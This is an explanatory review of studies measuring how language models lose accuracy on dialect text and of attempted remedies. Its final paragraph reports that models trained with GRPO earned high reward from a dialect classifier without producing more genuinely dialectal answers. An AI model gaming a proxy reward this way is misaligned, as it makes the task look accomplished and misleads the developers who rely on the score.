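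GPT-5's scores fit this explanation. On the 1,390 conversations about customs specific to one country, it scored 90.8% in standard Arabic and 92.4% in dialect. When the prompt named the country, which gave the standard version the same clue, the scores were 92.7% and 92.3%. Gemini's scores on these conversations show no such reversal, and for weaker models the gap may also have widened because they had more accuracy to lose. Fanar, for example, gained almost 23 points in standard Arabic when the prompt named the country. Still, naming the country gives a better measure of the dialect gap, because the information in the two versions is then more similar.

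Models are also better at choosing the right reply than at writing one. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to continue a conversation in a particular dialect, its text was fluent, but MBZUAI reports that an automatic dialect identifier matched it to the right country only 45% of the time. For the Emirates, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, the figure was zero. The identifier may confuse neighbouring dialects, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, GPT-5 could understand a user's Sudanese Arabic but reply in a different dialect.

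## English dialects and the newest models tested

The newest results from parallel dialect tests are for English. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 still answered fewer reasoning questions correctly in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than in standard English. The gap was only about three points, but because GPT-5.5 makes few errors in standard English, its error rate was about a third higher in AAVE.

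### From VALUE to ReDial

In *VALUE* (2022), Ziems, Chen and colleagues converted seven tests from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, into AAVE. Their program, a forerunner of Multi-VALUE, used rules for 11 features of the dialect and a list of 1,988 word pairs extracted from tweets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English encoder with 125 million parameters, on standard English and tested it on both the original and converted tests.

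On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.8%. It scored 82.1% on a smaller set of items that AAVE speakers had approved or rewritten, but there is no Standard English score for those items, so the extra loss may not be due to dialect. On RTE, a much smaller inference test, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.8%.

The team also applied one rule at a time to hypotheses that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Negative concord, as in "He don't have no camera", led to a wrong label in 6.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% for changes to verb endings. The most common error with negative concord was labelling a neutral hypothesis a contradiction, as a model would if it treated negation as a cue for contradiction. These percentages count only labels that changed from right to wrong. Word substitutions alone caused about 290 such changes (3% of the test items), but the full set of rules lowered accuracy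 by only 0.8 points, so many other answers probably changed from wrong to right.

ReDial has harder questions and human-written dialect text. Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite questions from seven existing tests, giving the coding problems to speakers with a computing background. A second speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers inspected every rewrite that it rejected three times in a row. They sent faulty rewrites back to the speakers until every rewrite passed.

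When the prompt contained only the problem, average accuracy across the models tested in 2024 fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Larger models were not always more robust. Llama 3 70B lost 6.6 points and the 8B version lost only 0.9, although the smaller model was much less accurate to begin with.

### GPT-5.5 and seven other models

Yang rebuilt ReDial, removed duplicates and tested eight models on the remaining 1,200 questions. The table gives accuracy when the models reasoned step by step. Each score is the unweighted average of the scores for coding, logic, mathematics and planning.

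| Model | Standard | AAVE | Gap | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, larger version (2025) | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 Mini (2026) | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 35% |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 12% |
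| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |

The three strongest models lost between 3.1 and 4.4 points on the dialect versions, well within the range of losses among the weaker models. High accuracy in standard English therefore did not mean a small loss on dialect.

Yang used McNemar's test with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, and the published scores allow a rough check of the results. GPT-5.5 answered 37 fewer questions correctly in AAVE. Even if as many answers switched between right and wrong across the dialects as its scores allow, p would be about .02 before correction. With 16 comparisons (eight models, with and without reasoning), the difference is certain to remain significant after correction if no more than about 155 answers switched. The larger Qwen model answered 52 fewer questions correctly, a difference large enough to remain significant regardless of how many switched.

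Lin and colleagues' 2024 tests found a gap of 2.6 points between standard English and dialect for GPT-o1, so there is no sign that newer models have closed it. The 2024 and 2026 versions of ReDial are not identical, but Llama 3.1 70B lost similar amounts on both with step-by-step reasoning, 4.9 points in 2024 and 4.4 in 2026.

### Why points and error rates disagree

As with GPT-o1 and Mistral in the original ReDial tests, the stronger model has the smaller gap but the larger increase in errors. GPT-5.5's error rate rises from 8.9% to 12.0%, or by 35%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 44.1% to 49.8%, or by 13%. (Weighting every question equally, instead of every task, gives increases of 32% and 13%.)

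Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.6%. This 3.7-point drop was slightly larger than the drop with reasoning, but errors rose by only 10% because the model was already making so many. A 35% increase in errors therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 handles AAVE worse than Llama does.

The two measures are useful for different purposes. For an AAVE speaker, GPT-5.5 is a better choice than Llama because it gives far fewer wrong answers in either variety. But for every three wrong answers GPT-5.5 gives a user of standard English, it gives an AAVE speaker about four. That difference matters for equal service, and it is easy to miss when reported as a gap of three points.

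### Did both versions get the same corrections?

Yang reports many corrections to the standard questions in the rebuilt test. These include using GPT-5 Mini to fix the grammar of one set of mathematics problems, capitalising names in logic questions and rewording the planning instructions. Yang also repaired questions that ReDial had corrupted, such as one that asked for a number in the "newman conway python_function" instead of the "newman conway sequence". Yang doesn't say in the paper whether the AAVE versions received matching repairs.

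If the AAVE questions did not get the same repairs as the standard ones, some of the gap has nothing to do with dialect. An AAVE question that still contained the corrupted name would be harder than its repaired standard version. The mismatch could also reduce the gap. Lin and colleagues had clarified some imprecise coding problems before the speakers rewrote them, but Yang used the original wording for the standard versions, so the AAVE versions may be clearer.

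Mismatched questions are unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's net loss, although it is only 37 answers and a few dozen such questions could account for all of it. The loss is spread over all four tasks, with 10 answers in coding, 13 in logic, 6 in mathematics and 8 in planning. The corrections differed from task to task, so a single faulty one would probably have concentrated the loss in one task. Yang's code is public, so anyone could compare the pairs and recalculate the gap without the doubtful ones.

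### Dialect text written by language models

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 test sets in AAVE and in Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. The prompt for each dialect included three example sentences from the electronic atlas that Multi-VALUE is based on. The team discarded rewrites that were nearly identical to the original, which makes the test harder than ordinary dialect text would be. Native speakers rated samples for faithfulness, and every dialect averaged above 6 out of 7.

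With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, lost between 2.5 and 3.6 points depending on the dialect, and o1 lost between 3.7 and 4.9. GPT-4o had written the dialect text but gained no visible advantage from this. It lost 5.2 points on average, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5), which was equally accurate in standard English. This makes it a little less likely that Latxa did well in Western Basque merely because it had written the text, though GPT-4o and Latxa may differ in this respect.

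The averages hide some strange results. An earlier version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues gives DeepSeek-V3's scores for each task. These are its scores in AAVE with step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | Standard | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| FOLIO (does a conclusion follow from the premises?) | 74.2% | 63.6% |
| WSC (which noun does a pronoun refer to?) | 88.4% | 51.6% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 74.3% | 86.5% |
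| Average of all 12 tasks | 87.4% | 82.1% |

COPA scores barely changed in AAVE, and the largest loss in any dialect was 2.4 points, in Jamaican English. On FOLIO, the task closest to NLI, the loss was more than ten points. WSC scores fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing in all five dialects. The model scored about 95% or more on COPA in the same dialects, so the dialects alone are unlikely to explain this drop. It is more likely that rewriting damaged many of the WSC questions, for example by changing the pronoun that the question asks about.

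Leaving out WSC reduces DeepSeek's average gap in AAVE from 5.3 to 2.4 points. Also leaving out MBPP, where the model did 12 points better in dialect, raises it to 3.9. Because one or two tasks change the average this much, it is a poor estimate of how much difficulty the dialect causes.

Another problem is that some dialect versions turn a neutral yes-or-no question into a request for confirmation. Gupta and colleagues list "He don't work on Mondays, right?" as the dialect version of "Does he work on Mondays?" The recorded answer to both is "no", and they count "yes" as a misunderstanding. But "yes" is a reasonable reply to the dialect version, where it can mean "that's right, he doesn't", so a model that answers "yes" may have understood the question.

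### Eighteen dialects and twenty kinds of learner English

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered far more varieties, converting six tests into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English, one for each combination of ten first languages and two proficiency levels. Gemma 2 27B rewrote each sentence one linguistic feature at a time, first checking whether the feature could apply and then following written steps. Llama 3.3 70B checked the meaning after every change and rejected changes that seemed to alter it.

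The paper reports maximum drops of 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learner English. Both seem to be differences in percentage points on WinoGrande, a commonsense test in which a model picks which of two options fits a blank. The 12.5% figure is close to the average loss over the 18 dialects for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, whose score fell from 86.4% to 74.0%. Losses in individual dialects were sometimes larger, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 68.3% in Newfoundland English.

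Gemini 2.5 Pro's WinoGrande score fell from 91.1% to an average of 44.8% across the ten basic-level learner varieties of English. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so random guessing should score about 50%. All seven models averaged below that on learner English, between 37% and 47%. Either they often failed to give a usable answer, or many of the answers marked correct no longer fitted the sentences.

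The rewriting process may have damaged some sentences. In one example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which a human reader might also struggle with. People reviewed a sample of the changes that the checking model had accepted and found that 83.6% preserved the meaning. If errors were independent, a sentence with three such changes would have a 58% chance (0.836³) of keeping its meaning. WinoGrande sentences in dialect averaged slightly more than three changes.

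In WinoGrande and WSC, changing one word can change which noun fits, so the largest losses in these two machine-written datasets may come mostly from the rewriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses are more believable on the tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, where it scored an average of 0.7 to 2.2 points lower in dialect.

### A 20% drop that counts only harmful flips

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used the Multi-VALUE rules of Ziems and colleagues to convert three question sets into six dialects. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini and reported accuracy drops of up to 20%.

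That figure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so it leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right. The largest drop was Gemma's on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, where it missed 21.6% of these questions in Singaporean English. But its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties, so about as many answers had changed from wrong to right. Many changes in both directions are unsurprising because Gemma's accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

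The overall drops are smaller, at most 5.6 points on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ and 2.6 on science questions. The largest overall drop, 6.1 points for GPT-4o mini on MMLU in Chicano English, cannot be entirely due to dialect. Pan and colleagues compare the dialect score on the 6,772 questions that the rules changed with the standard score on all 11,672. Only 4.8% of the correct answers became wrong, so dialect can have lowered the score by at most 4.8 points. The rest of the drop must come from the changed questions being harder in either variety.

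To find out which grammar matters most, the team applied single rules to questions the models had answered correctly. Three rules caused large losses in several dialects:

- "It" replaces "there" to say that something exists, as in "It's some milk in the fridge".
- The verb "be" disappears before a noun phrase, as in "She a doctor".
- "Y'all" replaces "you".

Each rule alone produced at least 45% of the loss from all the dialect's rules together, on the questions where that rule applied. In the American dialects, the share was 64% to 85%. Dropping "the", by contrast, rarely mattered.

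Pan and colleagues suggest training models on these few constructions, which would be much cheaper than collecting text in every dialect. The percentages may exaggerate the benefit, though, because they cover only questions where a particular rule applies and count only harmful flips. Almost any change of wording makes a model miss some questions it had answered correctly, so whichever rule is applied first may seem to cause most of the errors.

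### Human writing compared with generated text

The best comparison of human-written and rule-generated dialect uses the same questions for both. Lin and colleagues applied AAVE grammar rules to the standard ReDial questions, making anywhere from none to all of the possible changes, and tested five models. Accuracy generally fell as the number of dialect features rose. But even with every possible change, all the models except Phi-3 Mini, a small 2024 model, usually lost much less accuracy than they did on the human rewrites.

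Lin and colleagues conclude that grammar rules miss the way people talk. For instance, speakers changed an instruction to "encode" the final answer to "wrap that answer up", a phrase no rule would produce. This is a good reason to prefer human writing. But the speakers also added fillers, made the tone more casual and sometimes rewrote a coding problem as a conversation, so some of the extra loss could come from informality or longer questions.

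Accuracy gaps are not reliably smaller on dialect text written by a language model than on text written by people. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o lost 5.2 points on the model-written AAVE questions in EnDive and 4.3 on the human-written ones in ReDial. The two sets share six sources but contain different tasks, so this doesn't show which kind of text is harder. Converting text by rules probably underestimates the gap for AAVE, while using a language model can overestimate or underestimate it, depending on how often the model changes the meaning or leaves the text too close to Standard English.

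### What English can say about smaller languages

English has more training text than any other language and AAVE has tens of millions of speakers, yet the gap persists. This suggests that stronger models will not automatically close the gap in Basque or Slovenian dialects. GPT-5.5's three-point gap on AAVE cannot be used to estimate the gap in those dialects, because AAVE shares most of its spelling and vocabulary with standard English, whereas Cerkno respells many ordinary Slovenian words. GPT-4 lost 36.5 points on Cerkno.

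Lee and colleagues compared English dialects by their grammatical features and also found larger losses in those further from American English. Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English tended to score lowest, and Australian English did comparatively well. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of training text, since the low-scoring dialects have fewer speakers. The South Slavic results follow a similar pattern. However, the English results can't separate the effect of distance from that of limited training text, because dialects far from the standard also tend to have less text.

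Question type also limits the comparison, because Yang's rerun contains no COPA or conventional NLI questions. Its logic questions come closest, and GPT-5.5's score on them fell from 80.4% to 76.8%. GPT-5 showed almost no gap on multiple-choice questions in Arabic dialects, so a strong model's gap in English need not appear in another language or task. Models released after GPT-5.5 would have to be tested on the same paired questions to establish whether they show a gap.

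## Why models make more errors on dialect text, and what reduces them

Researchers have proposed several causes for models' extra errors on dialect text. A dialect may differ too much from the standard, its spelling may be unfamiliar, or the model may have seen too little of it in training. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may also split dialect words badly. These causes tend to occur together, because a dialect far from the standard usually has its own spellings and little written text, so comparing dialects rarely shows which one is responsible. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. A remedy that works is also evidence about the cause.

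### Distance from the standard

In 2025, Bengoetxea and colleagues measured the edit distance between the standard and dialect sentences in XNLIvar. Western Basque was furthest from the standard, followed by Central and then Navarrese. They conclude that dialects further from the standard are harder for models, but XLM-RoBERTa scored only 0.7 points lower on the Western pairs than on the Central ones, and the two sets contain mostly different sentences. Navarrese had the lowest accuracy despite being closest to the standard. The researchers attribute this to its small share of the data.

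A year later, Bengoetxea and colleagues found that the Western dialect was the closest to the standard in Parallel XNLIvar, probably because the person who adapted the text into the Central dialect had often changed the word order.

Edit distance counts a moved word as characters deleted in one place and inserted in another. Changing the standard Basque sentence *Mikelek ordenagailua itzali du* ("Mikel has switched off the computer") to the Western *Mikelek ordenagaillua amatatu dau* takes 8 edits: one for the extra *l*, six for the verb and one for the auxiliary. Moving *ordenagailua* to the end of the standard sentence takes about 20, although the result is still standard Basque.

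The measure also weights every character equally, regardless of how the change affects the sentence. Dropping "is" from "She is a doctor" takes three edits, counting the space, but Pan and colleagues found that this is one of the most harmful changes in English dialects. Swapping one common phrase for another takes many more edits and may do no harm.

Parallel XNLIvar could show which kind of distance better predicts model errors. Models should do best on the Western sentences if edit distance is the better predictor, and on the Central ones if the distance that dialectologists describe is better. Counting the words that each dialect sentence shares with the standard, in any order, would also be fairer than counting characters.

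Distance is a more convincing explanation when the differences are large, as between Cerkno and Torlak.

### Respelled words and replaced words

In the Spanish half of XNLIvar, accuracy was lower where speakers mostly respelled words, the opposite of what edit distance would predict. Respelling *fuerza* (force) as *fuersa* takes one edit, while replacing *construcción futura* (future construction) with *nuevos edificios* (new buildings) takes more than a dozen. The table gives accuracy in the translate-train set-up, with the number of pairs calculated from the published percentages.

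| Place | Main type of change | Pairs | XLM-RoBERTa | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Words and grammar | 150 | 84.67% | 81.33% |
| Uruguay | Words and grammar | 39 | 82.05% | 87.18% |
| Cuba | Spelling | 195 | 79.49% | 73.33% |
| Andalusia | Spelling | 165 | 70.91% | 69.09% |
| Tenerife | Spelling | 117 | 61.54% | 53.85% |

XLM-RoBERTa correctly answered about 84% of the pairs with replaced words and about 72% of the respelled pairs. Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that encoders have difficulty with non-standard spelling.

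Spelling cannot explain most of this 12-point difference. The respelled pairs make up 72% of the set, so if respelling lowered accuracy by 12 points, accuracy on the whole set would fall by more than 8 points, but it fell by at most 1.6. If the word changes did no harm, a 1.6-point drop would mean that respelling lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The sentences from Ecuador and Uruguay were probably easier in standard Spanish too.

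The translate-test results, where the encoder reads only English, also suggest that spelling has a smaller effect. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy was 23 points higher on the Ecuadorian pairs than on the Tenerife pairs in Spanish, and 13 points higher in English translation. Translation seems to have removed some of the difficulty, but accuracy was still lowest on the Tenerife pairs. Either the translator also got the respelled words wrong, or the sentences were hard regardless of their spelling.

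Controlled experiments support the idea that spelling matters. *We're Calling an Intervention* (2024) describes artificial changes to text that imitate different types of language variation. During fine-tuning, models adapted fairly well to new words and meanings but had trouble with changes to the characters inside a token, such as unconventional spellings.

One reason may be that the tokenizer splits *fuersa* into pieces the model has mostly seen in unrelated words, whereas the model has learned a good deal about the standard spelling, *fuerza*, from the many texts that contain it. By contrast, *pude*, which replaced *he podido* (I have been able) in one adaptation, is a common word with standard spelling.

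Replaced words are therefore easy for a model only if it already knows the replacements. The Vietnamese sentence *Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô* means "My wife doesn't know you", and five of its six words differ from the standard *Vợ tao không biết mày đâu*. *ViDia2Std* (Ta, Dinh and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, translated the dialect sentence as "I don't know what you're saying" but translated the standard version correctly.

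### Unfamiliar wording

Perplexity is a closer measure of unfamiliarity than edit distance because it depends on what a model has learned. The table shows the perplexity ratios Tran and colleagues calculated for the Vietnamese rewrites alongside the average loss over ten models and four tasks.

| Dialect group | Perplexity ratio | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | −0.42 |
| South | 1.49 | 1.81 |
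| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| Nghe An, Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | 6.17 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99. Each increase of 1 in the ratio goes with an extra loss of about 2.7 points.

Six groups are too few to prove a cause, and Tran and colleagues do not claim one. Anything else that increases from the North to the Hue region would produce the same pattern. For example, the Hue rewrites may contain more changed words, or they may lose the original meaning more often.

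The pattern also does not hold when the results are grouped by task. NLI has a higher perplexity ratio than multiple-choice questions (2.24 against 1.44) but a smaller loss (1.45 points against 2.55). This may be because the NLI premise stayed in standard Vietnamese and several models were already scoring close to chance. Across the six dialect groups, the correlation between the ratios and the NLI losses alone is 0.78.

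The ratios are not very precise. Average perplexity is almost the same for the Hue rewrites (263) and those from Nghe An and Ha Tinh (257). Their ratios differ more because Tran and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual pairs, so a few extreme pairs can raise the result. They also warn that a different scoring model might order the dialects differently.

The 2,400 individual rewrites would be a better test than the six averages. If unfamiliar wording causes errors, models should fail more often on rewrites with higher ratios within the same dialect. Tran and colleagues do not report this analysis.

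### Splitting words into tokens

The tokenizer is an obvious possible cause of the extra errors because it processes the text before the model does. In one of Yang's examples, *building* may be a single token while *buildin'* becomes three. Yang compared AAVE tweets with standard English rewrites and found that the AAVE versions averaged 0.07 more tokens per word.

Text with fewer tokens can still be harder for a model to predict. Yang also examined text that the Multi-VALUE grammar rules had converted into five dialects. The Indian and Singaporean English versions had fewer tokens than the standard text but were the least predictable of the five, with about four and five times the perplexity of the standard text.

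Yang then tested the tokenizer's role directly. Nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the ReDial reasoning questions twice, once with normal tokens and once with every character as a separate token, with no change to their parameters. This works because the models' token lists include single characters.

The dialect gap did not consistently shrink when models read single characters, as it should have if badly split words caused the errors. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, which is no more than chance would produce. The models were also less certain about the next token in the AAVE version in 93% of the question pairs, whether or not they read single characters. According to Yang's introduction, character input narrowed this difference in certainty, but the detailed results show no consistent change.

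The experiment shows that how the tokenizer splits words at test time is not the main cause of the extra errors. Tokenization during training could still contribute. The models learned from ordinary tokens, so if the tokenizer split dialect words badly, the models may have learned little about those words, and switching to characters afterwards would not fix that. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

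### What a model would learn from the two versions

When a model trains on a text, it calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each parameter so that the model predicts that text better. Yang calculated gradients for the two versions of each ReDial question without making the adjustments:

1. Calculate the gradient for the standard version and the gradient for the AAVE version.
2. Compress each gradient from billions of numbers to 8,192.
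3. Measure the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
4. Do the same for pairs of unrelated questions that are both in standard English.

The gradients for the AAVE and standard versions of a question were less alike than those for unrelated questions, with an average similarity of 0.35 against 0.57, even though the two versions mean the same thing. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text.

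The experiment included a useful control. Yang also damaged the standard questions at random and compared the damaged versions with the originals.

| Version compared with the standard question | Gradient similarity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Random characters inserted at a 5% rate | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| AAVE | 0.35 | 1.65 |
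| Random capital letters | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Alternating capital letters | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Alternating capitals alter the gradient more than AAVE does, even though they leave the words and grammar unchanged. Gradient similarity therefore seems to depend heavily on how the text looks. The unrelated standard questions may also look alike for reasons that have little to do with dialect. For example, all the planning questions have the same instructions.

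Gradient similarity did not predict errors either. It averaged 0.348 on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions and 0.354 on the others. Yang takes this as evidence that hard questions do not cause the gradient mismatch.

### Dialect costs more than random noise

On ReDial, AAVE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 points, while Yang's character noise and translations into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Text with 15% of its characters missing had higher perplexity than AAVE, but the models lost less accuracy on it. So unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the drop on AAVE.

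Dialect grammar may be harder for models to handle than typing errors because it changes the small words that show how the parts of a question fit together. Typing errors may cause less trouble because they are common in training data and models can often recover a misspelled word from its context.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the dialect versions. A program made the noisy versions from the standard text, so they contain the same information and instructions. People wrote the AAVE versions, which are more informal and may still contain faults that Yang repaired in the standard ones.

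The translation figure is also surprisingly low, given that Yang's six languages include Khmer and Yoruba, which models of this size usually handle badly. If the range covers all six, many of the models' answers may not have depended much on the wording of the question.

Yang also looked for a cause in later training, where developers often use a reward model to score answers and teach a language model which ones people prefer. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after a standard question and after its AAVE version. On average, they scored the answer slightly higher after the standard version for coding and slightly higher after the AAVE version for logic and planning. GPT-5.5 and most of the other models in Yang's benchmark did worse in AAVE on logic and planning too, so a simple reward penalty for dialect does not explain the gap.

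Yang's abstract says the disadvantage accumulates at every step of language modelling. The experiments show that models process dialect differently at each step, but they don't show that any of these differences lowers accuracy. The paper acknowledges that Yang trained no models and could examine the inner workings of only fairly small open ones.

### Converting dialect to the standard first

If dialect wording causes the errors, removing it should prevent them. Normalisation does this by rewriting a dialect sentence in the standard variety before the model reads it. Ta and colleagues built a normalisation system for Vietnamese from 13,657 Facebook comments covering all 63 provinces that existed at the time. Nine native speakers cleaned up the comments and wrote a standard version of each. The team then trained mBART-large-50, a translation model with 611 million parameters, on these pairs.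 Its output differed from the human version by about one word in eight, measured by word error rate.

They then tested a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, on 1,603 sentences. Its accuracy rose from 50.59% on the dialect text to 62.13% on the converted text. Conversion corrected 265 answers and made 80 correct answers wrong, a net gain far larger than chance would explain. Among positive sentences, however, it corrected 12 answers and made 28 wrong.

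Translation into English improved too. A language model judged the translations of 600 dialect sentences by six systems and decided whether each was acceptable.

| Translation system | Dialect text | Converted text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 11.3% | 22.3% | 11.0 |
| Google Cloud | 38.3% | 45.8% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.0% | 57.0% | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.3% | 64.2% | 12.8 |
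| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5% | 63.2% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.8% | 67.0% | 5.2 |

The best system gained the least, probably because it could already translate more of the dialect. Conversion also made 252 translations worse. The researchers attributed 44 of these to the converter, 118 to the translation system and 90 to inconsistent judging. Inconsistent judging presumably produced some of the apparent improvements too, but the researchers did not examine those.

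These results are good evidence that the wording caused many of the errors, since the classifier and the translation systems stayed the same. They don't show whether words, spelling or grammar mattered most. Comparing a converter that corrects only spelling with one that also replaces words would help to separate these effects.

The results also don't show how much of the dialect gap is removed by conversion. Ta and colleagues had a human-written standard version of every test sentence but did not report the classifier's accuracy on those versions. Conversion would have removed most of the gap if that accuracy was 65%, but only about a third if it was 85%. Two language models supplied the sentiment labels treated as correct, which adds some uncertainty.

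Annotators earned only $0.038 a pair, so collecting all the pairs cost about $520, though it would cost much more where wages are higher. Once the pairs are collected, every question still needs an extra pass through the converter. The smaller ViT5 converter, with 310 million parameters, did almost as well as mBART.

Neither Ta and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues tested conversion on NLI or commonsense questions. Conversion may be riskier on these tasks, because a small change in meaning can turn an entailment into a neutral pair. Ta and colleagues found that their converter sometimes replaced specialised terms with ordinary words.

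The closest evidence for NLI comes from the Basque translate-test set-up, where translating dialect text into English instead of standard Basque did not reduce the gap between dialect and standard text. Conversion helps only if the converter processes the dialect more accurately than the model does.

### More training on dialect text

Another remedy is to train the model on more dialect text. The gains from adding a few dialect sentences to a prompt and Latxa's small loss on Western Basque both suggest that this could work, although Latxa had generated the Western Basque test itself. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued training three open models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 national and regional varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions and answers.

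The table shows average scores on GLUE and on VALUE, its AAVE version. Each cell gives the score before the extra training, after it, and after fine-tuning.

| Model | GLUE (standard) | VALUE (AAVE) | Gap before | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 59.1 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 50.3 → 65.6 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 46.6 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 38.8 → 43.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.6 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 42.3 → 43.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

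The gap shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAVE. Llama's gap shrank mostly because it got worse at standard English. Gemma lost 9 points in AAVE and 12 in standard English, so its smaller gap doesn't benefit speakers of either. The gaps are approximate because the GLUE average may cover more tests than VALUE, which converts only seven of them. Azurmendi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their largest Basque encoder.

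Training on the dialect text lowered every model's AAVE score at first. Qwen's gain came during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Painter and colleagues did not fine-tune a model without the dialect training for comparison, so Qwen might have gained as much without it. AAVE was not among the 18 varieties in the dialect text, so the test measures whether training on some dialects helps with another.

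On sentiment classification in British, Indian and Australian English, which the training text included, Qwen's score rose from 86.1% to 90.2%, but Llama's and Gemma's scores each fell by more than two points.

Repetition may explain some of the damage. The paper reports 64,000 training steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts sequences, the models trained on almost 33 million sequences drawn from only 20 million tokens, so the same sentences must have been repeated many times. A shorter run, or one that mixed in standard text, might have done less harm.

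Dialect text is also hard to collect. Painter and colleagues had to ask a separate team for access to each part of the corpus, and some teams never replied. Cleaning then removed almost half of the tokens. Most dialects have no comparable collection.

Even Qwen's gain in understanding did not carry over to writing. Painter and colleagues searched the models' answers for words and constructions typical of each dialect. For Indian English, they found almost none after the extra training or the ordinary fine-tuning. The features became common only after fine-tuning on answers that the Multi-VALUE rules had converted into the dialect. After this training, 38% of the answers in Indian English contained at least one such feature, compared with 10% in Northern British English and 3% in Australian English.

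Dialect fine-tuning made Llama's answers noticeably more dialectal in Indian English and Northern British English, but not in Australian English. Two annotators per variety compared these answers with Llama's answers after ordinary fine-tuning. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal in 84% of cases for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English.

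Rewarding the models for using more dialect features did not improve on this. GRPO earned the highest reward for dialect features, but Llama and Qwen produced the fewest typical features when trained with it, as counted by a separate program. A language-model judge also compared three methods directly on Llama and rated GRPO's output the least dialectal in all three varieties. The reward came from a classifier trained on rule-converted text, and the models had apparently learned to score well on the classifier without sounding more like speakers of the dialect.
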